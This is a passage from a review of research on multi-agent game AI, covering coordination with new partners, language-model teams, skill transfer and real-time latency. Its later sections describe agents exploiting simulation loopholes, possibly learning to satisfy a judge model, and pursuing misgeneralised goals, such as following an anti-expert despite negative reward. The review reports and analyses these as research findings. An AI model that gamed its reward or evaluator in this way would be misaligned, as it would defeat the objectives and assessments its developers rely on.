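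*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses an example to show why agents can fail with new partners. Two players must pick the same card without communicating. An agent that trains with a copy of itself may learn to pick the leftmost card, while an agent from a separate training run may learn to pick the rightmost. Each agent always succeeds with its own copy, but the two always fail together. One remedy, *Other-Play*, trains agents to avoid such arbitrary choices, but if nothing distinguishes the cards, the agents can only guess.

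A *cross-play matrix* shows how common such failures are. Researchers train several agents separately and test every pair. In this invented example, agents A, B and C come from three training runs, and each entry is the pair's score in points.

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 | 19 | 15 |
| B | 6 | 22 | 8 | 12 |
| C | 19 | 8 | 18 | 15 |

The diagonal contains the self-play scores. As *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) explains, researchers compare the average on the diagonal with the average of all the other entries:

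self-play = (20 + 22 + 18) / 3 = 20

cross-play = (6 + 19 + 6 + 8 + 19 + 8) / 6 = 11

The 9-point gap suggests that the agents depend on habits they formed with their training partners. The individual entries show that A and C work well together, so they probably learned compatible habits, while B learned something different.

The matrix can also help separate individual skill from compatibility. If a pair's score depended only on how good its members were, each entry would equal the row average plus the column average minus the overall average of 14. Two copies of B would then score 12 + 12 − 14 = 10, the lowest predicted score in the matrix, but they actually score 22, the highest. A and B would score 13 together, but they score only 6. A rating based on random teammates would rank B last, even though two copies of B form the best pair.

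In its evaluation matches, DeepMind mixed FTW agents with people, scripted bots and separately trained, simpler versions of the agent. However, Jaderberg and colleagues don't report a cross-play comparison between separate runs of the full FTW training. Such a test would show whether each population had developed its own habits.

In simpler games, cross-play gaps can be very large. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) compares methods on Overcooked V2, a cooking game with hidden information. On one layout, which requires partners to agree on a convention while they play, ordinary self-play agents scored 145 with their training partners and −81 with partners from another training run. The negative score means penalties outweighed rewards.

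*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* introduced *Fictitious Co-Play*, one of several methods researchers had designed to solve this problem. The method first trains a set of self-play agents in separate runs and saves earlier versions of each, then trains a new agent to work with all of them. Partners from different runs have different conventions, and the earlier versions are less skilled. On the same Overcooked V2 layout, this method scored only 35 with its training partners and 6 with others.

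Chirra and colleagues instead asked language models to write a program that would play the game. Each model could test its program only with copies of itself, but its instructions required the program to work with independently written partners. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with themselves and 172 with programs from separate sessions. GPT-6 Astra's scored 161 and 155. On a wider layout of the same kind, however, programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with themselves and 120 with others.

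Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six layouts. Separate sessions with one model may still produce similar programs, so pairing them may not fully test cooperation with an unfamiliar partner. But Chirra and colleagues also found that programs written by different families of models worked together. This is strong evidence that recent models can write strategies that don't depend on a familiar partner. However, the tests took place in a small kitchen seen from above, with no opponents, so they provide little evidence about whether the same approach would work from pixels in a shooter.

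*JaxAHT* (2026) compares several training methods for ad hoc teamwork in Overcooked, Hanabi and a foraging game, and finds that none is consistently best when all are given equal computing power. Methods that build a model of the teammate helped mainly when the partners had distinct roles.

### Scores and human ratings

People may not enjoy playing with the partner that gives them the highest score. Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, in which players can't see their own cards and depend on limited hints from others. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best learned agent had averaged 15.8 points with members of a board game club, compared with 15 for the best rule-based agent and 17 for pairs of people on an online platform. Yet people regarded rule-based agents as better teammates. These agents follow conventions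 that people already use, so their hints are probably easier to understand. The scores came from different experiments, so the 0.8-point difference between the agents means little, but it doesn't explain why people preferred the rule-based ones.

Newer learned agents did better. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people played Hanabi with several kinds of agent and answered eight questions about performance and teamwork after every four games. Agents trained with off-belief learning, a method that discourages them from reading private meanings into each other's moves, received some of the highest teamwork ratings and were among the best on objective measures. People's earlier preference for rule-based partners therefore seems to have been a reaction to particular learned agents rather than to learned agents in general.

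Scores and preferences also agreed in Overcooked, where agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored higher with people than the alternatives did, and people preferred them.

Knowing whether a partner is human can affect how people rate it. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. They found out whether each partner was human after playing but before filling in the questionnaire, so their expectations of machines could affect their answers but not how they played. DeepMind's survey is less open to this bias if its players answered without knowing which teammates were agents.

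### Teams of language models

Agents based on language models can talk to one another, so researchers can test communication directly. In MineCollab, a set of Minecraft tasks White and colleagues built for their platform, two to five agents cook meals, craft objects or construct buildings. The agents start with different materials, and in construction tasks one agent may be able to use only stone and another only wood. They act through 47 text commands, so they don't have to steer or interpret images.

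White and colleagues hid information from some agents to test how well the others passed it on. In one kind of cooking task, an agent may have to bake a cake when only its teammate has the recipe. In some crafting tasks, an agent can't see the steps for making the object. Every model did worse when the agents had to communicate these plans. *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks*, a conference version of the work, reports a drop of up to 15%, while the main text of the longer paper says over 15%. This is fairly good evidence of a communication problem, because the goal stayed the same and only access to the plan changed. Some agents never asked for the missing instructions, and others received them but failed to carry them out.

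Success in cooking and crafting also fell as agents were added, from as much as 90% with two agents to below 30% with five, even though no agent had more to do. Agents cooked the same dish twice or competed for the same furnace. In construction tasks, one agent sometimes laid a layer of stone that another destroyed. Some of the decline may come from the platform itself, which lets only two agents talk at a time, so a team of five needs several conversations to share one fact.

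The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 64% of cooking tasks and 47% of crafting tasks. It is now several generations old, so these figures are poor evidence of what current models can do.

Agents sometimes cooperate better when they communicate less. *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (2026) added a filter that sends a message only if it seems useful enough to justify sending. The average number of messages fell from 51 to 14, and the agents completed more tasks. The complete system still succeeded only 32.8% of the time.

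*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested larger teams. Its benchmark has 100 tasks for 3 to 20 agents with different skills and equipment. In one task, miners collect ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths make weapons from the bars. The game uses a flat world of 1,056 by 768 tiles rather than a 3D one, and the agents take turns. A single command can make an agent walk to a monster, fight it and collect what it drops. These simplifications make teams less likely to fail because of poor aim or navigation, but they also remove the time pressure of a shooter.

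The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52.0% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.0%, GPT-5 Mini 36.0% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20.0%. Shu and colleagues call these frontier models, but most are small, inexpensive versions, and their developers had already released much stronger ones. The results therefore don't show how well the best language-model teams could perform in late 2026.

To measure how much of a team's effort was useful, Shu and colleagues introduced *causal collaboration effectiveness*, or CCE. They start with the action that completed the task and work backwards one round at a time. At each round, a language model judges which actions made the later useful actions possible. If a lumberjack's delivery of logs allowed a woodworker to make a staff, the delivery counts, and so does cutting the wood. The measure is

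CCE = number of contributing actions / number of all actions

In one example, 12 of the 27 actions contributed, for a score of 44.4%. A failed task scores zero, whatever the agents did. A human judge agreed with the model on 69 of 84 decisions about individual actions.

When Gemini 3 Flash's team of agents succeeded at a task, 60.9% of their actions contributed to the success. The team succeeded at about 52% of tasks, and its average CCE was only 0.320 because failed tasks count as zero. Shu and colleagues conclude from this average that less than a third of the agents' actions contributed to success, which is misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5's share of contributing actions in successful tasks was slightly higher, at 65.3%, but it succeeded less often.

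CCE also measures waste more directly than cooperation. Three agents that each complete a separate part of a task without contact could all score perfectly. The causal graph records when one agent's action helps another, so counting those links would better measure whether the agents depended on each other.

Shu and colleagues' other comparisons with Gemini 3 Flash are more informative about communication:

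| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Team with a shared plan written by people, but no messages | 17.6% |
| Team without messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with everyone's skills and equipment | 28.6% |
| Ordinary team | 52.0% |
| Team with one agent that sees all messages and coordinates | 60.0% |

Judging from the percentages, each special arrangement probably ran on only about 35 tasks. On a subset of that size, the ordinary team completed 54.3%. Messages more than doubled the success rate, a difference too large to dismiss as chance. A shared plan appeared to lower the rate, but only by about two tasks, so that effect is much less certain. Comparing the team with a single agent doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork, because a team can also take more actions in each round.

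An agent can be good at a game and still coordinate badly. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) measured coordination separately from ordinary play in ALEM, a survival game in which some achievements require agents to act together or hand a task over within a short time. At the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary achievements but only 4.2% for coordinated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% for ordinary achievements and 17.5% for coordinated ones. Of the features tested, communication contributed most to coordination. Teams of different models earned more from ordinary achievements than teams of one model, but less from coordinated ones, much as separately trained agents can fail when they are paired in cross-play.

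Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) separate individual ability from teamwork more strictly in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, scoring a model only on tasks it can solve alone when it has all the facts. Their 240 tasks involve conversations, files and software tools instead of a 3D world, and a scripted teammate creates a problem, for example by leaving out a fact without realising that it matters. These problems lowered every model's score by 20 to 47 percentage points.

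The strongest models passed 88% of the tests that required sharing and seeking information. They may have largely overcome a problem that White and colleagues saw in 2025, the failure to ask for missing facts. They passed only 45% of the tests in which an upset colleague stopped contributing. General capability predicted much of a model's overall score as a teammate, but models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points.

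## Does skill carry over to new maps, games and tasks?

Winning in familiar conditions doesn't show whether an agent's skills would work elsewhere. Researchers check this by testing for *transfer*, the use of skill learned in one setting to do better in another. Success on a test that differs more from training is evidence of a more general skill.

| What changes | Example | What success would show |
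|---|---|---|
| The map | Capture the flag in an unfamiliar maze | The agent did not just memorise routes |
| The other players | New teammates, or four players a side instead of two | Its play does not depend on the habits of its training partners |
| The rules | Collecting flags with no opponents | It can use parts of its skill without the rest |
| The game | A survival game instead of a shooter | What it learned about seeing, moving and acting is not tied to one game |
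| The kind of task | Steering a robot, or solving a maths problem | The game taught something useful outside games |

Researchers call transfer *near* when little has changed and *far* when a lot has, without an agreed boundary between them.

The amount of practice matters too. In a *zero-shot* test, the agent gets no further training before the new setting. In a *fine-tuning* test, it gets some training on the new task, and researchers check whether it learns faster or ends up better than an agent that starts with random weights. Fine-tuning can reveal skills that need some adjustment, but only a zero-shot test shows how an agent copes with a change it hasn't trained for.

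### New maps and team sizes

There is fairly strong evidence that skill carries over to new maps of the same game. DeepMind generated new indoor capture-the-flag mazes for each match and reserved some of the random seeds for testing. It also made 1,000 outdoor maps and kept ten for testing. It rotated the mazes at random so that agents couldn't use the painted sky as a compass. FTW beat people on unfamiliar mazes, so memorised routes can't explain its wins.

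Jaderberg and colleagues also varied team and maze size. On indoor maps, they trained the agents only in teams of two, in mazes 13 or 17 cells wide. They tested them in teams of one to four, in mazes up to 21 cells wide, and concluded that the agents generalised to these conditions. But a win rate against other learning agents can hide a loss of skill, because if they all play worse in teams of four, the best of them will still win most of its matches. Quake's scripted bots are a more useful comparison, since their play doesn't depend on training. Agents trained in teams of four would be better still, but Jaderberg and colleagues report none.

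The FTW agent, trained on capture the flag, also played fetch, which changes the rules by removing the opponents. It collected 84% as many flags as an FTW agent trained only on fetch. The version without the two speeds of memory collected 77% as many as its own fetch-trained counterpart. Most of the skill carried over in both cases, but fetch only removes things from capture the flag, so it requires nothing that the agents had not already practised.

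DeepMind later extended its training methods to the full game of Quake III Arena, which has more game modes, more gadgets and the maps that professionals play. According to DeepMind, early agents could play several modes competitively and were starting to challenge the company's own researchers in test matches. But DeepMind doesn't report that the original FTW agents could play the other modes without further training.

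### How much variety an agent needs

FTW trained on many maps and with many partners, so its results can't show how much each kind of variety contributed. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) varied the two separately in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Their version of capture the flag is a grid world with two players a side. They trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 generated maps and tested them on 100 new ones. Each agent trained only with copies of itself, which kept partner variety constant.

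| Training maps | Elo rating on a map that all the agents trained on | Elo rating on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

Elo ratings are relative, so they compare agents only within a column. On new maps, the ratings predict that agents trained on 10,000 maps will beat agents trained on 100 about 67% of the time. On the shared training map, they predict that the agents trained on 100 maps will win 67%. Training on more maps therefore helped on new maps but hurt somewhat on familiar ones. The benefit on new maps also shrank quickly as the number of training maps grew, and agents trained on 10,000 maps should win only 53% of matches against agents trained on 1,000.

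The agents that trained on a single map did worst even on that map. McKee and colleagues suggest that learning to navigate one large map is hard when rewards are rare and there are no easier maps to start on. Part of the 1,111-point difference on new maps may therefore come from agents that never learned to play well on any map, rather than from memorisation.

McKee and colleagues ran the same experiment on Overcooked and two other grid-world games. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding, and in HarvestPatch, six players pick apples that grow back only if some remain nearby. In all four games, the difference in performance between training maps and new maps approached zero with around 1,000 training maps.

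Variety in the other players had less consistent effects. McKee and colleagues trained populations of different sizes on one map each and measured how often two members of a population acted differently in the same situation. Larger populations were more varied in every game. In capture the flag, the rating rose from 751 for an agent trained alone to 1145 for a population of 16, a gap at which the higher-rated side would win about 91% of matches. Larger populations also did better in Overcooked, but population size made no detectable difference in Traffic Navigation or HarvestPatch. One possible reason is that an opponent in capture the flag can exploit a weakness, while a driver who avoids collisions with one partner can probably avoid them with most others. All these matches took place on the training maps, so they show transfer only to new players.

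### Hide-and-seek

Competition in one game might even teach skills that are useful in quite different tasks. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) with a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers play among walls, movable boxes and ramps. Players can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each hider gets a reward of 1 at every step when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of the game, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

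Nobody gets a reward for touching a box or a ramp. The agents also receive the positions and speeds of the things in view instead of images, so they don't have to learn to recognise anything. Training by self-play produced six strategies in turn:

| Strategy | What the players do | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early in training |
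| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

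Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve, a process that Baker and colleagues call an *autocurriculum*. This process depended on variety in the environment. All six strategies appeared when Baker and colleagues randomized the walls, team sizes, boxes and starting positions, but only two appeared when they removed the walls and fixed everything else.

Box surfing was possible because the simulation lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it has grabbed moves with it. An agent standing on a box can therefore drive it across the floor, which a person on a real crate could not do. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. They also saw hiders run out of the play area carrying boxes as shields.

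Another surprising strategy exploited the rules rather than the physics. In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time, when the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Both this strategy and box surfing work in the game as written, but they will not transfer to a setting that lacks the same loophole, so a robot could not learn to surf on boxes from this simulation.

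Baker and colleagues then gave the trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and controls. They fine-tuned the agents on four of the tasks and compared them with agents that started from random weights and agents that had first trained to explore. The exploring agents had been rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely been in. For the fifth task, object counting, they froze the network and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from its memory. They published learning curves instead of a list of final scores, and the differences were small.

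| Task | What the agent has to do | Agents trained on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Remember how many boxes went left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than the explorers |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
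| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from random weights, but slightly slower to learn |

Shelter construction most resembles what the hiders had done for millions of games, yet they had no advantage at it. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents could move objects precisely in hide-and-seek but could not use this ability elsewhere after a small amount of training.

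Comparing agents saved at different stages of training also suggests that memory and navigation carried over to some extent, while tool use did not. Agents from the running-and-chasing stage had never used a tool, yet they did about as well on the two construction tasks as agents from later stages. On lock and return, agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first.

Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse separately. The test may also have contributed, because before each task the researchers reset the last layer of the network, which turns its internal representation into actions. An agent could keep what it had learned about boxes and rooms but had to relearn how to act on it. This makes the test better suited to finding useful representations than ready-made behaviour.

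Skills transferred much more easily when the game stayed the same. The hiders' reward fell only gradually as Baker and colleagues increased the number of hiders from three to six or the number of ramps from two to four, without training the agents further. Some decline was inevitable because these changes make hiding harder for any player.

### Training on many games

Baker and colleagues expected skills to become easier to reuse as training environments became more diverse. DeepMind's XLand project, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), made training much more diverse by generating both 3D worlds and multiplayer games to play in those worlds. Agents trained in successive generations, each learning partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

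An average score across many games can hide failures on some of them. An agent that averages 80% may score 80% on every game, or it may score 100% on four-fifths of the games and zero on the rest. DeepMind therefore put the scores on a common scale and looked at percentiles. The tenth percentile would be 80% for the consistent agent and zero for the uneven one.

The XLand agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the tasks held back from training, and people could not do those tasks either. The agents also learned quickly when DeepMind fine-tuned them on complex tasks outside the range of their training. These results are more encouraging than those from hide-and-seek, and they fit the idea that one game offers too little variety. But the two projects used different tasks and training methods, so comparing them can't show that variety explains the difference. The held-out tasks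 also came from the same generator as the training tasks, so success at them shows that agents can handle new combinations of familiar parts, but not that they can play a game another company designed.

### Games the agent has never played

Commercial games provide that harder test. Google DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) learned from human play to follow short instructions, such as "Go to the campfire", in several 3D games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) presents a successor built on Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the faster models in Google's Gemini family. Both agents look at the screen and use a keyboard and mouse, so transfer is possible in principle because a new game has the same form of input and output as the old ones.

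SIMA 2 first learned from recordings of people playing, each paired with a written instruction, and from a smaller set of examples to which Gemini Pro had added reasoning and dialogue. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks where software could check whether it had succeeded. The training covered seven commercial games and three research environments, in which SIMA 2 completed roughly twice as many tasks as its predecessor, SIMA 1.

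SIMA Team kept ASKA and Minecraft out of training. In ASKA, the player builds a Viking village. For Minecraft, the team used 50 types of task from the MineDojo collection. The two games test slightly different things. Gemini had already learned a lot about Minecraft, because the internet is full of text and video about it. ASKA only came out in June 2024, so prior knowledge was less likely to help.

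SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 types of task (52%), including mining coal and fighting zombies, while SIMA 1 completed only two, digging up dirt and fighting spiders. SIMA 2 tried each type in 15 different worlds, and a type seems to have counted as completed if SIMA 2 succeeded in any of them, so its success rate per attempt could be lower than 52%.

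SIMA Team also tested people who had played other video games but neither ASKA nor Minecraft. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 32% of selected ASKA tasks and 19% of selected Minecraft tasks. SIMA Team concludes that the agent's initial ability is approaching a newcomer's, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly. The comparison also doesn't measure how fast people improve. SIMA Team found that people learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks, after which they no longer counted as beginners.

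These tests had no rival players or teammates who were also learning. They provide evidence that seeing, moving and following instructions can carry over to a new game, but not that teamwork or competitive play can. Even in its training games, combat remained one of SIMA 2's weaker areas.

### What the language model contributes

Both Gemini and the game training were necessary for these results. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments. The more capable Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even though SIMA Team had put considerable effort into the prompts. SIMA 1 had learned to control characters but had no general-purpose language model, and in ASKA it could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right beside it.

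Some of SIMA 2's abilities must have come from Gemini. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its game training was in English. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it went to the red one. In The Gunk, another game outside its training, it had to clean up slime with a suction tool that wasn't in any of the training games. It read the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen and worked out that it should hold down the mouse button. A person gave it instructions throughout the 15 to 20 minutes it played, so this shows that it could carry out unfamiliar steps but doesn't show whether it could plan its way through the game.

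It is harder to say how much of the improvement in new games is due to Gemini, because SIMA 2 also had different training data from SIMA 1, including an additional game and the examples with written reasoning. The SIMA Team reports scores for Gemini models without game training only in the training environments, not in ASKA or Minecraft. The most informative missing experiment would be to give the same game training to a network that had never learned from text.

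SIMA 2 could also improve in a new game without human recordings. In ASKA, a Gemini model scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. At first it reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but it eventually passed all of them, and its average score overtook that of people with several hours' experience of the game. Because it had practised those tasks, this is evidence of learning rather than zero-shot transfer. The same Gemini model also provided the scores for both training and the final result, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to produce behaviour that this model scores highly. More convincing evidence comes from a separate test in which SIMA 2, after further practice on tasks that Gemini had set, built a shelter within an hour under human instruction and got much further in the game than before.

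There is little evidence of transfer outside games. SIMA 2 could find its way to landmarks in photorealistic scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. Practising in generated cities also improved its performance on most tasks in generated natural landscapes. The SIMA Team hopes such skills will eventually help control robots, but did not test a robot.

Game training made SIMA 2 worse than the original Gemini model on written tests. It scored 8.4% lower on a coding test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, and they are small compared with the complete loss of conversational ability that other researchers have seen after training on actions alone. The losses are probably a side effect of retraining a network for a new purpose, so they don't rule out games teaching something useful for mathematics,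 but these results give no evidence that the games did so.

### When the skill carries over but the goal does not

An agent can also keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a 3D world with obstacles and coloured spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres in an order that changes from game to game, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, a scripted expert visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it instead of working out the order by trial and error.

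Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent still followed it, avoiding obstacles as well as before while its reward became increasingly negative. The agent's observations included the reward, so it had the information to detect the mistake. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced this agent, also reports that the agent kept repeating a wrong route after the demonstrator had left.

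This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Shah and colleagues say it occurs when an agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting but behaves as if it had a different one. The agent doesn't have to want anything or represent a goal internally. A simple loss of skill doesn't count. For example, when Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. Doing nothing usually earns a reward of about 0 or 1, so the agent would have done better with the anti-expert if its skills had failed to transfer.

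The reward was correct throughout. The problem was that two different rules earned the same reward in training:

E_train[R | follow the partner] = E_train[R | visit the spheres in the correct order]

With the anti-expert, their results came apart:

E_test[R | follow the partner] < 0 < E_test[R | visit the spheres in the correct order]

The agent trained only in the first situation, so reinforcement learning gave the intended rule no advantage. In such cases, the rule an agent learns depends on chance and on what its network learns most easily.

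*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a simpler example from another video game. An agent received a reward only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The label is open to some doubt. Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if a little extra training would let it do the task well, and they call this definition provisional. An agent that had always had an expert to follow might never have learned to find the order alone. Its failure would then be partly one of ability, though the result would be the same for the person who relied on it.

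More varied training can help, but only if it includes situations where the two rules lead to different actions. Shah and colleagues show this with a small grid world in which an agent gets a reward for apples and can pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games nearly always had monsters around. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step games had also trained without monsters around and did not have this problem. The agent that followed the anti-expert had trained in a large range of generated worlds, but this variety didn't help because the expert was right in all of them.

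DeepMind's indoor capture-the-flag mazes had a similar regularity, because each team's base was always in that team's colour, red or blue. An agent could learn to look for the flag or to run to the room in the other team's colour, and both rules would work equally well in every new maze. Swapping the colours of the bases would show which rule the FTW agent had learned, but Jaderberg and colleagues report no such test.

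## What happens to language models when the game does not wait for them?

An agent that can choose the right action in a new game must still choose it in time. Most multi-agent tests of language models remove this problem because they are *turn-based*, meaning the game stops after every step until each agent has chosen an action. In *real-time* tests, the game runs at a fixed rate and uses whatever actions have arrived.

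The difference mattered less for agents like FTW, whose network was small enough to choose fifteen actions a second. A large multimodal model often takes several seconds, because it generates its answer piece by piece and usually runs on a distant server. The time between an observation and the resulting action is the agent's *latency*. If it is L seconds, an action based on the image at time t takes effect at t + L, when a moving opponent may be somewhere else. The agent also can't choose more than 1/L actions a second, even when the decisions are easy.

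### How ROAR keeps time

ROAR, the four-player shooter that Wang and colleagues presented in October 2026, can run in either way. Players move, aim and shoot in a square arena full of obstacles, and a match lasts up to five minutes. There are four levels:

- *Cooperative*: four agents collect coins while turrets fire at them. The score is mostly the share of the coins that the team collects, with a small bonus for hunting chickens.
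- *Competitive*: four agents fight until one is left, while a toxic zone closes in from the edges. Defeating opponents earns up to 0.75 and surviving earns up to 0.25.
- *Mixed*: two teams of two fight each other, with similar scoring.
- *Single-agent*: one agent collects coins in a smaller arena.

The game and the agents run independently, on separate threads. Each agent shares two small stores of data with the game. The game writes the latest observation into one, and the agent writes its chosen action into the other. At every step, the game checks for a new action from each agent, applies it for that step only, and deletes it. If there is no new action, that agent's character does nothing for that step.

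Wang and colleagues used steps of 250 milliseconds, close to a person's simple reaction time, and 40 milliseconds, a common update interval in robotics. Gemini 3.1 Pro typically took 3.2 seconds to respond, so with the shorter steps

3.2 / 0.04 = 80 steps

pass for each decision. The character acts in one of them and stands still for the other 79. In a five-minute match of 7,500 steps, the model makes only about 94 decisions. If facing a turret takes ten steps of turning, the turn lasts 32 seconds. With 250-millisecond steps, about 13 steps pass per decision.

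ROAR makes an agent stand still until its next action arrives, which is a severe default for a shooter. A human player can hold down a key to cross a room while thinking about something else. If ROAR instead repeated the agent's last movement, slow agents would cover more ground but also run into more walls. The scores therefore depend partly on this rule, and Wang and colleagues report no test of a different one.

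### What happened on each level

The table shows scores on the cooperative level. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters (the adjustable values in its network). E4B is also a small model.

| Player | Typical response time | Turn-based | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
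| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 s | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Scripted bot | almost none | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from far ahead of every other player to behind two much smaller models. Qwen-3.5 27B had the highest score of the language models at the fastest setting, 0.11, but only because it started with a modest score and lost less of it. The scripted bot, which follows simple hand-written rules, beat them all in real time. It uses information that the models also receive and, like them, has to turn towards its targets step by step.

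Wang and colleagues conclude that cooperation is particularly sensitive to delay, because teammates have to coordinate while the game changes around them. The single-agent level gives reason to doubt this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about as much there. Its score fell by 0.77 points, from 0.93 to 0.16, compared with a fall of 0.74 on the cooperative level. Most of the cooperative loss may therefore come from four characters each moving too rarely. The score under delay was lower on the cooperative level, but that level also has a larger arena and a higher coin target.

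When the game did not wait, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed more of its shots and escaped turrets less often. It hit a target with 82% of its shots in turn-based play and 23% with 40-millisecond steps. Turrets need time to aim, so a player who moves promptly can escape. Turrets that had locked onto the model's characters hit them 31% of the time in turn-based play and 89% of the time at the fastest setting, about as often as they hit a player that acted at random.

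Scores in the competitive level are harder to interpret, because the opponents slow down too. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.82 to 0.54 and GPT-5.4 from 0.54 to 0.33, while Gemma-4 E4B rose from 0.07 to 0.11. The small model probably gained because its strongest opponents had become less dangerous, not because it played better. In a second tournament, with only open models, the scripted bot and a random player, Gemma-4 E4B defeated nobody at any speed but still scored between 0.12 and 0.14 for surviving. Delay also reversed a ranking in that tournament. The bot scored 0.25 to Qwen-3.5 27B's 0.45 in turn-based play, but led 0.31 to 0.25 with 40-millisecond steps.

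The strongest models also scored lower in the mixed level, where Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 0.85 to 0.63 and GPT-5.4 from 0.65 to 0.30.

### When extra thought costs too much time

In some games, playing slowly barely reduces a model's success. Wang and colleagues added the same real-time system to TeamCraft, where agents build things in Minecraft, and TDW-Cook, where they cook in a simulated kitchen. Gemini 3.1 Pro played each game twenty times per setting, using only images. In TeamCraft it succeeded nine times in turn-based play and eight times with 40-millisecond steps, and in TDW-Cook it succeeded eleven times in both settings. In ROAR, by contrast, its successes fell from fourteen to one.

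One would expect this result from the tasks. Yi and colleagues found that working slowly has no consequences in earlier Minecraft benchmarks, including TeamCraft. A wall that an agent plans to extend will still be there three seconds later. However, the comparison covers only three games, and Wang and colleagues caution that it doesn't rank whole genres by sensitivity to delay.

Methods that improve decisions can also delay them. Under central control, a single model sees what all four characters see and chooses all their actions. This improved cooperative scores in turn-based play, but increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's typical response time from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds. When the game did not wait for the model, the benefit shrank with 250-millisecond steps. With 40-millisecond steps, central control helped little or not at all, and could do worse than separate control.

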